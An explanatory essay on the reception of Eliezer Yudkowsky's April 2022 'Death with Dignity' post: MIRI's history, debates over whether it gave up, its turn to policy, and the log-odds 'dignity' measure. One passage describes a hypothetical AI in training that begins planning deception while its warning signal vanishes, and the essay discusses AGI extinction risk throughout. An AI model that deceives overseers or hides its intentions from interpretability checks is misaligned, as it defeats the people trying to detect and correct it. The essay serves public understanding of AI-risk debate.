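# The reception of MIRI's "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022

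## What MIRI's leaders said in 2022 and what led up to it

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted an essay titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that humanity would not solve AI alignment and would die as a result. He proposed that people working on the problem aim to "die with slightly more dignity". Readers have since argued about whether he was right, whether his advice was good for those who took it, and whether he should have published it.

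Alignment is the problem of making a highly capable AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. People worry most about aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or outdo people across nearly all intellectual work, because its makers might get no chance to correct it if it went wrong. People in the field often express their pessimism as p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term has since spread well beyond the field. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer opened a 2023 Senate forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom).

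MIRI is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and one of the oldest organizations in the field. LessWrong is the forum of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who want to reason better, many of whom came to the subject through Yudkowsky's writing. LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Effective altruism is a neighboring movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Several effective altruist organizations had named AI an important cause, as MIRI noted when it introduced itself to the movement in *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*. These circles overlap, and they included many of the people who worked on alignment or funded it.

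### From the founding to a failed research program

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence entails greater morality. He came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to alignment. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until after its 2012 conference, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In those years it put much of its effort into building communities, including the rationalist community. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematical study of what it means for a system to hold beliefs, pursue goals and reason about itself. Nate Soares, a researcher there, became executive director in 2015.

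In 2017 MIRI began the research program that later failed. It called 2017 a "big transitional year" because the new projects relied much more on hands-on programming. Modern AI systems are produced by gradient descent, in which a program makes many small adjustments to an enormous number of numerical settings until the system's outputs score well. Nobody designs the resulting machinery, which is hard to read. Soares and his colleagues hoped to find a different basis for AI, one that people could align. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists their goals as new low-level foundations for optimization, parts of cognition that would be transparent to an observer, and experiments on specific alignment problems. MIRI kept most of the work unpublished, so outsiders could judge little of it.

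At the end of 2019 MIRI still reported steady progress, though its staff were disappointed with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the domain, or a flaw in the underlying theory. Part of the problem was slow progress. Soares thought alignment had to be solved before AGI arrived, and he argued that researchers moving too slowly to meet that deadline would do better to give up and try something else. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) was milder, reporting less concrete progress than expected and a search for "new angles of attack".

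MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their own plan, and they also remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the other proposals they had seen, as they wrote in the December 2020 strategy update that carried Soares's verdict. The update was still much less pessimistic than the April post. Soares and others had some hope for the theory behind the failed projects, and some staff began trying to rescue the projects. The leaders were considering several options for the organization, such as housing a wider range of approaches or committing to an entirely new one after a period of exploration. Money was not the constraint. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, and it skipped its usual winter fundraiser partly because it wanted firmer plans to show donors.

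### The conversations of late 2021

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a more promising plan, debating other researchers and writing up its leaders' views. Many of the debates took place in online chats, which MIRI began publishing as a series in November 2021. The series ended in March 2022 with a public question session, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares took part alongside more hopeful researchers, including Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah.

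The clearest forerunner of the April post is *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the edited transcript of a chat Yudkowsky held in September 2021 with a group of invited and mostly anonymous guests. One guest asked what he would have the field's researchers work on if he could decide. He answered that he did not know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. His remaining hope was for a "miracle", meaning some fact that broke his model of the situation in a favorable direction. He said that preparing for an unknown miracle probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", where the mainline is the course of events he actually expected. He reasoned that people who had worked competently along that course, even towards failure, would be better placed to use a miracle if one came.

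When the guests pressed Yudkowsky on where the difficulty lay, he called it technical. He said that even if the leading laboratories cooperated, somebody else would build AGI three months or two years later, and nobody could align a system powerful enough to stop them in that time. A guest objected that this sounded like a large failure of coordination, since humanity could in principle agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that no remotely plausible degree of coordination would be enough. MIRI's leaders later put more hope in coordination, because the public and policymakers took the risk more seriously than they had expected. In 2023 they made policy and communications their priority and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. They were still no more hopeful about solving alignment in time.

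Another guest asked what more dignity would look like in practice. Yudkowsky suggested persuading AGI laboratories to stop publishing their work and to coordinate rather than race. He also suggested that national-security officials explain to their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it was as bad as a full nuclear launch. He was not sure anyone could actually do these things, and he asked people to talk to him before trying because he thought such attempts could easily backfire. He had less to suggest for alignment research itself, since he did not know what to try either.

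Yudkowsky thought Christiano, who looks for ways people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, was one of the few "trying to have real foundational ideas". He considered those ideas "all wrong", but thought something might go right with ten more people like Christiano. He expected Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, to get "far too little done far too late", but considered him exceptional because his work was at least on a path to something important. Most of the rest of the field's output seemed to Yudkowsky "fake or pointless or predictable".

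Some participants disagreed. Steve Omohundro, who agreed to be named, thought that mathematical proofs about a system's behavior could keep useful AI within safe limits. Yudkowsky answered that no provable fact about a system's arithmetic would settle whether it was trying to kill people. An anonymous guest said that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Anyone who read the transcript had therefore seen the forecast, the talk of dignity and the hope for a miracle months before the April post, and had seen other people in the field dispute them.

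### What the April post contains

Yudkowsky opened with his conclusion that it was "obvious at this point" that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard. Since survival was unattainable, he argued, people should try to help humanity die with a little more dignity. He gave his reasons only in outline. He wrote that MIRI had not solved the problem and knew it, and that Christiano's schemes had no chance of working before DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, destroyed the world.

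Yudkowsky discussed Olah's work at more length, through an imagined scene. Someone at DeepMind uses methods like Olah's and finds a speculative hint that the system in training may be starting to plan a deception. Management asks what to do, but nobody knows, because detecting such a plan does not show anyone how to build a system that will not deceive. Management carries on, reasoning that the hint is uncertain, that rivals are close behind, and that nothing would help anyway if the gloomiest people are right. Soon the warning signal vanishes. Yudkowsky added that even if DeepMind and its rival Anthropic became alarmed and stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would then destroy the world perhaps a year later.

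It is hard for anyone who accepts a forecast like this to stay motivated, because even doubling the chance of survival takes it, in Yudkowsky's rounding, "from 0% to 0%". He proposed that people aim instead for humanity to die with more dignity. He measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, a logarithmic scale of its chances, so a project earns dignity only by making survival more likely. In his view, humanity dies with more dignity if lab managers receive a clear warning and override it for reasonable-sounding reasons than if nobody notices anything. He thought that without Olah, it would be much more likely that nobody even tried to read an AI's intentions. He also thought MIRI's own attempt was worth making because somebody had to find out whether a serious effort would be enough to solve the problem.

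Yudkowsky admitted that enough dignity might add up to not dying, and that people who had prepared well could take advantage if his model turned out to be wrong in some helpful way. But he told readers not to count on such an error. He argued that when an engineer is wrong about the fundamentals of rocketry, the rocket usually explodes sooner than expected rather than flying perfectly on half the fuel.

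Most of the post consists of questions from an imaginary reader. The first is whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. Yudkowsky replied, "Don't be ridiculous", since giving up would not improve the odds. In the same answer, he wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time partly off and "trying a little less hard".

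The imaginary reader then offers a clever scheme for saving the world and asks why not assume that the objections to it are wrong, since everyone is dead anyway if they are right. Yudkowsky's most basic objection was that the worlds that survive would instead be ones where people had kept the likely outcome in mind and were ready when something unexpected happened. He called an assumption like the reader's a "comfortable improbability" and added that in practice people do not stop at one. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a one in ten chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real. He also distrusted the schemes themselves. He thought that in a domain this treacherous, a plan that looks 40% likely to work on paper has no chance in practice, and that desperate plans tend to do harm and use up resources that better plans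 need.

Yudkowsky's advice on conduct was conventional, even strict. He said people should not run through the streets wailing. If they must break down, they should do it alone or with a trusted friend, because public hysteria makes the belief look like something only unstable people hold. He also opposed comforting lies, because if good people lie, others can't learn anything from what they say, and good people will be unable to coordinate when it matters. He rejected desperate crimes in a good cause because they would not save the world in real life, so nothing could be gained by committing them: "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." He advised anyone who cannot see unprompted why robbing a bank for the poor would turn out badly to trust ordinary moral intuition instead of reasoning from consequences.

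Yudkowsky also considered the objection that publishing such plain talk of doom might drive some readers to do something foolish. He conceded that it might, but said that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, that this had not worked, and that there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt. The argument about publishing is separate from the others, because a reader can accept the forecast but reject the attitude he recommended towards it, or accept both and still think he should have kept them to himself.

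### One leader's post, and the case that followed

MIRI had announced nothing, although the post's title is worded like an official notice. Yudkowsky was writing in the first person on a forum, in a post that ends by playing on its April Fools' Day date, and Soares was the executive director. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive reviewed the organization's changes of strategy and listed none for April 2022. He also wrote that giving up would be a mistake. Whatever the leadership thought of the slogan, it broadly shared Yudkowsky's pessimism. The chief executive presented the dire outlook as MIRI's own and quoted the "incredibly grim" passage of 2021 to illustrate it.

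Nine weeks later, on 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky published a fuller argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which set out his reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. He set a low bar for success, saying he would accept an AGI that performed some decisive feat of engineering if it had a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. Nearly all the difficulty, he wrote, lay in reaching "less than certainty of killing literally everyone". Readers in April had seen his conclusion without most of this argument, unless they had followed the transcripts.

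In an undated listing of LessWrong's 2022 posts, compiled after that year's end, the April post had 338 karma and 545 comments, compared with 905 and 701 for the June list. It was the only one of the fifty highest-scoring posts with more comments than karma. Karma is not a count of voters, since downvotes subtract from it and established users' votes weigh more, but the ratio suggests that people wanted to argue with the post. LessWrong's users later voted on which 2022 posts had proved good or important. According to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 333 users took part and ranked the June list first and the April post second among 168 eligible posts. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", came third, so a high rank does not show that the voters agreed with a post.

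## Joke, strategy or surrender: what the post committed MIRI to

Readers disagreed about whether the April post was an April Fool's joke or a sincere forecast, and about whether MIRI had adopted a new strategy or given up. Each reading had some basis in the post. Yudkowsky published it on 1 April and ended it with an exchange about whether he was joking, yet he stated his forecast without hedging. He put MIRI's name and the word "strategy" in the title, and he asked people to aim for a better death.

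Commenters read the post in very different ways. One asked, "completely seriously", how LessWrong's readers could help with MIRI's new strategy besides doing their own alignment research. AI_WAIFU wrote that trying to help humanity die with dignity was, on an emotional level, "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds. Others asked whether the post was a joke, although Yudkowsky had apparently answered that in the post itself.

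### The way out in the last question

Yudkowsky answers in the final exchange with the imaginary reader, which he labeled Q6. Just before it, he described people who might panic at his plain talk as the antagonists of the story, but wrote that one should still offer them "an easy line of retreat". In Q6, which is that line of retreat, the reader points to the date and asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!" and then amends his answer, saying the post is a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate, since nobody should hear such news without warning.

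The reader is relieved, but Yudkowsky adds that only the reader can decide which mental world to live in. He says the way to decide is to figure out what is true and let nothing else count. When the reader would rather be told the answer, Yudkowsky points out that many effective altruists disapprove of simply believing one person. He adds that plenty of serious people will say that AGI is thirty years away and that nobody has solidly refuted all the plans for alignment. He expects readers who find this persuasive to be happier, more productive and less disruptive if they go on believing it. Finally, the reader asks whether to keep some small probability that Yudkowsky is right. Yudkowsky would rather the reader did not, or kept it only as a reason to stay out of the gloomy people's way.

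Yudkowsky retracts nothing in the exchange. He lets frightened readers leave and tells the rest to work out the truth for themselves. One commenter thought, roughly, that Yudkowsky meant what he wrote but had chosen the date to give people who could not bear to believe it an excuse not to. The commenter was unsure, though, and wondered whether Yudkowsky had exaggerated the danger for the occasion. Another reader, who strongly downvoted the post, thought people kept asking because Q6 settled nothing. This reader wanted MIRI's leaders to explain how Yudkowsky's writing over the previous year related to the organization's official strategy, because MIRI depended on communities that needed to know what it was doing.

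Q6 is also in some tension with Yudkowsky's own advice against comforting lies, because anyone who believed "Why, of course!" was comforted by a falsehood. The answer is closer to irony than to deception, since he amended it at once and told readers to find out what was true. It still did some of the harm he had warned about, because some readers could no longer tell how much of the post to believe.

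### Bensinger's clarification

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, tried to clear this up in a comment. He noted that Yudkowsky and Soares had seen and endorsed it, which makes it the nearest thing to an official statement about the post. According to Bensinger, only the title and the answer to Q6 were jokes. In the answer, Yudkowsky was half pretending that the rest of the post was a joke. The title was a joke because neither expecting doom nor adopting a frame of mind that helps one keep working is a strategy.

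Bensinger rejected the suggestion that the post previewed something Yudkowsky might have to say later. Yudkowsky already believed what it said. Some phrases, such as the "0%" chance of survival, were loose talk, but Bensinger thought they were no looser than Yudkowsky's usual style. Yudkowsky was also sincere about the attitude he recommended. He had found it fairly motivating himself and offered it to people who shared his pessimism as a guard against self-deception.

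Bensinger then listed five things someone might mean by saying MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity", and marked each true or false.

| Possible meaning | Bensinger's verdict | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| A plurality of MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, think humanity's chances are very low and will keep running MIRI accordingly | True | He added that this differed little from much of MIRI's past |
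| Everyone on MIRI's research team thinks the chances are extremely low, say below 5% | False | A small staff survey from the year before |
| MIRI will require its researchers to think in terms of death with dignity | False | MIRI dictates neither its researchers' p(doom) nor how they motivate themselves |
| MIRI has given up on reducing existential risk from AI | False, "obviously" | He gave none |
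| MIRI is making pessimism part of its identity and will refuse to become more hopeful if the situation improves | False, "obviously" | He gave none |

Bensinger said that low expectations were not new at MIRI, and used Soares's views as an example. In 2014, before Soares became executive director, the *Financial Times* reported that he gave only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares raised humanity's chances to double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where he was impressed by the cooperative spirit and by the competence of some important participants. He lowered them again when the political situation worsened and he decided that those participants were less competent than he had thought.

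Bensinger could only guess why Yudkowsky had written the post when he did. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had gradually become gloomier and less sure which concrete actions would help most. He thought they had also come to believe that survival was likelier if the wider community talked much more candidly and produced more people who thought clearly about the problem. If he was right, publishing the post was an attempt to improve the odds, which is hard to reconcile with surrender.

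The commenter Bensinger was answering found this helpful, but told him that nobody should be surprised at the confusion if this was his best guess at what the post meant. Yudkowsky had joked about which parts were jokes. The commenter had read the title as announcing a change in MIRI's general philosophy, though not in its research agenda. The mistake was understandable, because in the transcripts of the previous months Yudkowsky had dismissed both MIRI's recent work and most of the alternatives. The commenter thought a significant minority of readers found it plausible that MIRI had no coherent strategy for the moment. MIRI might have had much less explaining to do if it had published several of Bensinger's points earlier.

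Bensinger answered that MIRI had said similar things publicly several times, but he agreed that a post collecting them was overdue. He also suspected that the commenter wanted people to meet a higher standard before publishing a high p(doom) than a low one. He argued that both are factual claims about the world and deserve the same scrutiny. The commenter denied wanting this, and objected that Yudkowsky had published a very extreme probability without explaining his reasoning or what had changed his mind. This was a fair description of the April post, which came before *AGI Ruin*.

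The commenter also asked what researchers outside MIRI should do if Yudkowsky expected nearly all their work to fail. Yudkowsky had not told them to quit or to join MIRI, and some felt he had left them "hung out to dry". Bensinger suggested trying new approaches to alignment, especially making AI systems easier to understand or finding more intelligible ways to build them. He also suggested recruiting physicists, resolving the field's major disagreements, and building teams that could run first-rate experiments if a promising idea appeared. In the 2021 transcript, Yudkowsky had similarly wanted a way to run fairly large, unpublished machine-learning projects with people he could trust. He thought any world that got its miracle would probably need this ability, but he did not know how to create it.

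Bensinger offered these as suggestions to the field, not as MIRI policy. They show that someone could accept the forecast and still have plenty to do. By the end of the exchange, the commenter conceded that MIRI was not necessarily responsible for correcting people who took a statement out of context. Many of those alarmed seemed not to have read the full post. Still, the commenter thought MIRI would find it harder to work with others while they misunderstood it.

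MIRI's leaders could easily have prevented one part of the confusion. Yudkowsky attributes a strategy to MIRI only in the post's title, and anyone who saw nothing else would have had no reason to treat it as a joke. A later commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who otherwise defended Yudkowsky, agreed that he should not have framed the post as an April Fool's piece. The commenter assumed Yudkowsky had not expected it to have so much effect, partly because he had said nearly the same thing in November 2021.

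### Whether MIRI "gave up"

Even after Bensinger's clarification, some people still said MIRI had given up. In 2023 the LessWrong user Raemon published a post arguing that it had not. Raemon at first called this obvious but came to regret the word, because people use it to bludgeon others in arguments. Raemon also found that some thoughtful people sincerely meant something different by "giving up".

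Bensinger still thought it was obvious that MIRI had not given up. To believe otherwise, he argued, a reader had to overlook Yudkowsky's definition of dignity, which requires trying to lower the probability of catastrophe. The reader also had to take a joke title literally or forget that MIRI employed people other than Yudkowsky, and had to assume that its leaders wrote long essays about AI risk for fun or that anyone sad or burned out must have stopped trying. Bensinger compared MIRI to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor people. If GiveDirectly paused most of its donations because it found they were not reaching the poor cost-effectively, he wrote, that would be very different from giving up on fighting poverty.

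One commenter said MIRI seemed to be giving up because it had produced little that outsiders could see. Raemon replied that, given what MIRI's leaders believed, the published conversations and *AGI Ruin* were important work, and so was telling other researchers why their plans would fail. The commenter conceded much of this but had been thinking of direct alignment research from 2017 to 2021. From 2013 to 2016, MIRI had run workshops and published far more research. The commenter thought people could reasonably have suspected, long before the April post, that MIRI was giving up.

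Bensinger thought this combined two misunderstandings. Because MIRI published less between 2017 and 2020, some people might have concluded that it was doing less research, which was not necessarily true. Others might have misread its leaders' pessimistic writing after 2021. As he remembered it, MIRI put communication first before about 2013, mixed communication with research until 2016, put research first from 2017 to 2020, and returned to communication in 2021. On this account, the return to communication began before the April post, so the post could not have caused it.

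The staff could also point to current research. Three people were still working full time on one part of the failed 2017 program. MIRI was still funding Scott Garrabrant's work on agent foundations, including research retreats and workshops with another institute. It had also launched the Visible Thoughts project, which one staff member admitted was no "stunning exemplar of efficient success". Outsiders could check some of this but had little way to judge the unpublished research.

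Raemon conceded that MIRI had "at least temporarily" given up on carrying out technical research agendas itself. Duncan Sabien, who helped run one of its research teams, thought this was true only of the leaders. By his account, if asked whether they regularly spent working hours on a direct technical research agenda, Yudkowsky and Soares would both have said yes in 2020 and no in 2023.

Bensinger agreed with Sabien and explained that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer saw any technical agenda promising enough to work on themselves or to make MIRI's overriding priority. They were still looking, and he wrote that MIRI would "jump on" a good idea that it could help with. He could see an argument for describing MIRI as adrift, but he rejected the claim that its leaders knew what to do and no longer wanted to do it.

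Another commenter doubted that MIRI should let its research lapse, even for a while. If somebody found the hoped-for insight, the commenter argued, people would have to turn it quickly into mathematics, then designs, then code, and an organization can lose those skills within a few years as its staff leave. The commenter suggested that MIRI stay in practice by working on unfinished problems in decision theory, such as how to write a program with limited computing power that follows the theories MIRI's researchers favored. Sabien replied that agent foundations research had faltered when the team went remote and its membership changed, but had never stopped.

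Somebody else remarked that an organization without a plan usually does some busywork to show that it is not lazy. Bensinger thought that would be silly, because MIRI had plenty of actions worth taking that would probably achieve little. It lacked a strategy with more than a tiny chance of saving the world. The most promising long shots were so different that few actions would help with many of them.

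By this point the two sides agreed on most of the facts. Yudkowsky and Soares had stopped doing the kind of research MIRI was known for, but MIRI as a whole was still working to prevent a catastrophe. People who judged the organization by its two best-known members could say it had given up, though both were still writing and looking for something better to try. The defense came mostly from current or former MIRI staff, who knew the organization best but also had reason to defend it. MIRI's conduct in the following years is therefore a useful further check.

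### From research to public campaigning

In 2023 Yudkowsky took his case to the general public with a short TED talk and an article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. In both he described alignment as an unsolved problem. A defender of MIRI's approach pointed out in the discussion under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that he did not go into detail about how hard he thought it was.

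That update, which MIRI published in early 2024, was its first strategy update since December 2020. People who had asked in 2022 what MIRI was doing waited well over a year for an official answer, and its newsletter lapsed in the meantime. MIRI said it would probably prioritize policy and communication over research from then on. It described candor as a good default and as a way of bringing its ideas into the "Overton window", the range of positions that people treat as respectable in public debate.

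When its newsletter resumed after nearly two years, MIRI (2024) said it hoped governments would agree to a halt, which should last "for a very long time", long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward. MIRI continued to support some technical research.

MIRI's communications plan followed from this. It reasoned that elected politicians want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more of the public demands it. It therefore planned to make most of its material introductory. It also planned to keep arguing with technical experts, partly because they became its most committed advocates and partly because only they could hold its claims to a high standard.

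MIRI's later campaign did, on a much larger scale, the plain talking that Yudkowsky had defended in the April post. But it also depended on persuading the public and then governments. Yudkowsky had written that "nobody's going to listen" in the end to the people who understood the danger, and that getting people to listen was not the main problem anyway. If the post had been a strategy, the campaign would have reversed it.

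Some readers thought MIRI was now giving up too much on technical work. One argued in the comments on the update that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was out of reach. The commenter compared them to nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, because they shared a mistaken idea of absolute rest. Einstein then made rapid progress without that idea. The commenter thought policy work was worth doing but wanted more support for people developing their own approaches.

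Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's two best-known researchers, had moved a long way from that position. Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that he no longer expected civilization as it stood to solve alignment, even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. Commenters quoted a statement that both thought people should not attempt technical alignment at humanity's present level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. One commenter proposed trying a longer training program for researchers before "throwing up our hands". Others asked why MIRI itself did not fund work on enhancement, and one reply was that MIRI would more likely encourage others to do it.

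The strongest evidence for the surrender reading dates from after the April post. In 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares had no promising research plan. By 2024 they seemed to have largely given up hope that unenhanced people could find one in any realistic amount of time. But they had chosen another route to survival, which was to stop AI development until somebody could solve the problem.

The writer Wei Dai worried that the new campaign relied too heavily on the claim that alignment is hard. If researchers appeared to make progress over the next few years, he said, MIRI could lose credibility and struggle to warn about anything else. Another commenter replied that MIRI was right to say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if events proved it wrong. The defender who had cited the *TIME* article agreed, and said that major progress on alignment would be a real reason to be less confident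 in a shutdown.

The chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took a similar view of the organization itself, writing in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI should drop any of its typical beliefs or strategies that turned out to be wrong. Bensinger had likewise denied in 2022 that MIRI would stay pessimistic whatever happened. MIRI has since changed its mind about what governments might agree to, which gives that denial some support. Its leaders have not become more hopeful about alignment, so nobody has yet seen whether they would give up that part of the forecast if the evidence turned against it.

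In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which made the case against building superintelligence to a general readership. MIRI had never attempted anything like it. When MIRI raised money later that year, a potential donor asked for help judging its future projects. A staff member admitted that past work offered little guidance because MIRI planned to try new things, but suggested the book and its publicity as partial evidence that MIRI could succeed at something unfamiliar.

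For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to produce less new material, respond more to the news, and help other people use its existing material to warn their own audiences. Its governance staff would work out how to halt the development of superintelligence, from broad plans to small details, and discuss the results with policymakers and think tanks.

This evidence best fits a sincere forecast. MIRI's leaders repeated their pessimism under the organization's name and built a campaign on it, so only the title and Q6 could have been jokes. The campaign is weaker evidence against surrender because it began in earnest only after the public had started to take AI risk seriously, so it can't show how hard MIRI was trying in April 2022. The best evidence for that period is the research MIRI was still funding and the arguments its leaders were still publishing. Both suggest that MIRI had lost its plan but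 kept working.

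## Dignity measured in log-odds

To give hopeless work some value, Yudkowsky defined dignity by a formula. If p is humanity's chance of survival, the odds of survival are p divided by 1 − p, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds(p) = log₂( p / (1 − p) )

With base two, the unit is the bit. One bit is one dignity point, and a project earns it by doubling humanity's odds:

dignity points = log₂( odds with the project / odds without it )

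The log-odds of survival are zero at an even chance, fall without limit as the chance approaches zero, and rise without limit as it approaches certainty. Two increases in the chance of survival can therefore differ greatly in size and still add the same amount of dignity.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Log-odds in bits | Dignity points gained | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 1:999 to 2:998 | −9.96 to −8.96 | about 1 | 0.1 |
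| 50% to 66.7% | 1:1 to 2:1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 16.7 |

Yudkowsky wrote loosely of doubling the chance of survival. Near zero, this is almost the same as doubling the odds, but doubling a 50% chance would make survival certain. The 2021 blog post *Defence from extinction and log-odds* also applies the log-odds scale to extinction risk. It notes that log-odds "stretches out" probabilities near zero and one, which is useful when a small difference between two probabilities matters a lot.

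### What the unit was for

Someone who raises humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% barely changes the likely outcome, but measured in log-odds, they contribute about one bit, as much as someone who raises it from 50% to about 67%. Yudkowsky joked that anyone who earns humanity one dignity point dies with a hundred of their own.

A LessWrong writer later described three ways out of a trap in which people stop working because they can't make humanity's survival likely. They can change their psychology so that poor odds no longer stop them, which would be best but has rarely worked. They can change their beliefs and become hopeful. Or they can change their goal, as Yudkowsky proposed, from survival, which is all or nothing, to raising the log-odds of survival, which they can do by any amount. The writer warned that changing one's beliefs or goals is risky.

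Expected value can justify working at long odds without logarithms. With about eight billion people alive, an extra 0.1 percentage points of survival saves eight million lives on average. *On expected utility, part 2* defends choices that will probably fail but are worth making for what they might achieve. Suppose someone is always indifferent between saving some number of lives for certain and a coin flip that saves twice as many or nobody. Applying that preference seven times, they must be indifferent between saving one life for certain and a 0.8% chance of saving 128. Dignity points give someone who reasons this way no new reason to work. They may still make the work feel less futile, though one commenter who read the measure as a way to justify working at near-zero odds was "not compelled by it".

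Paul Christiano, whose research the April post had dismissed, disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked much of its wording, but he liked scoring actions by log-odds because it helps optimists and pessimists talk to each other. He imagined a major research success at a time when he put the risk of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky put it at 99%. The success might lower their estimates to 10% and 98%. Although only Christiano's estimate would fall by half, the gains in log-odds would be similar, at about 1.2 bits for him and 1.0 bit for Yudkowsky.

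Another commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark, without knowing how many dials it has. Learning one digit gains log₂(10) bits, or about 3.3. Two people can agree on that figure even if one thinks two digits remain and the other thinks nine do.

A third commenter offered a simple model in which the agreement is exact. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold T, and that quality follows a logistic distribution with mean m and spread s. The log-odds of success, in natural units, are then (m − T) / s. Raising m by one unit adds 1/s whatever the value of T, so people who disagree about how hard alignment is can still agree on what a piece of research is worth. But with a normal distribution, whose tails thin out faster, the same unit of research would gain a pessimist more bits than an optimist.

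Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how doomed humanity was to begin with, and less about how much a given success would help. That may be true of the spectacular success he imagined, but it is less plausible for ordinary research, since Yudkowsky thought little of most of the field's output and would presumably have scored it near zero.

### The objection that log-odds is incoherent

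One commenter objected that maximizing log-odds is incoherent because it conflicts with the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem, a standard result in decision theory about choosing between gambles. As the LessWrong writer EJT explains of theorems of this type, a person's preferences fit the pattern of maximizing expected utility if and only if they obey certain axioms. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the only outcomes are survival and extinction, anyone who obeys the axioms and prefers survival must prefer the higher chance of it.

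A person who averages log-odds can prefer the option with the lower overall chance of survival. The commenter compared a sure 0.5% chance of survival with a fair coin flip between 0.1% and 1%, which gives an overall chance of 0.55%. The coin flip's two possible results have log-odds of −9.96 and −6.63, which average −8.30, equivalent to a chance of about 0.32%. Averaging therefore favours the sure 0.5%, whose log-odds are −7.64. Taking the log-odds of the overall 0.55% chance instead would favour the coin flip.

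Measuring dignity in log-odds could reward people for avoiding information. Suppose researchers put humanity's chance of survival at 0.55% because they think it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, and an experiment would tell them which. The log-odds are −7.50 bits before the experiment and will average −8.30 bits afterwards, so just learning the answer lowers dignity by 0.8 bits on average.

The penalty can outweigh real benefits. If the good result let researchers raise the chance of survival from 1% to 2%, running the experiment would lift the overall chance from 0.55% to 1.05%. The average log-odds would still fall to −7.79, so someone maximizing that average would refuse to run it. Yudkowsky could hardly accept that refusal, since he had told readers to keep facing reality to the end.

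Maximizing average log-odds of survival makes people too cautious when the chance is below 50% and too willing to gamble when it is above. Log-odds is concave below 50%, so a gamble between two chances in that range scores lower than a sure chance equal to their average. Above 50% it is convex, so the gamble scores higher. For example, a coin flip between a 99% and a 99.9% chance of survival gives an overall chance of 99.45%, but its average log-odds correspond to about 99.68%. Someone maximizing average log-odds would take the coin flip over a sure 99.5%, even though this makes extinction more likely.

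Someone who breaks the VNM axioms is not maximizing expected utility. Showing that this harms them requires a further argument, which usually describes a series of trades that would leave them worse off for certain. EJT cautions that such arguments rest on substantive assumptions that might be false. The objection to log-odds doesn't depend on such arguments, because the person in the commenter's example already ends up with a lower chance of the one thing they want.

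### Yudkowsky's reply about bankrolls

Yudkowsky answered that log-odds is a guide for the short term, and that in the long term "you play for absolute probabilities." He compared the short-term rule to a gambler staking only a fraction of the bankroll on each bet, and gave the example of a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the whole bankroll and a 49% chance of losing it.

The bet gains 2% on average, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. But a gambler who takes it ten times in a row has only about one chance in 840 of ending with 1,024 times the original sum, and otherwise has nothing. The average result is still a gain of 22%. A gambler who maximizes the average logarithm of the bankroll would never stake everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. At these odds, if a winning stake pays its own amount, this gambler would stake 2% of the bankroll each time. The typical bankroll then grows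 by only about 0.02% per bet, but it grows about sevenfold over 10,000 bets.

Yudkowsky gave three conditions for playing this way: the player expects further chances to multiply the bankroll, expects no later chances to gain a fixed lump sum, and will eventually reach a point where more money matters less. The bankroll corresponds to humanity's odds of survival.

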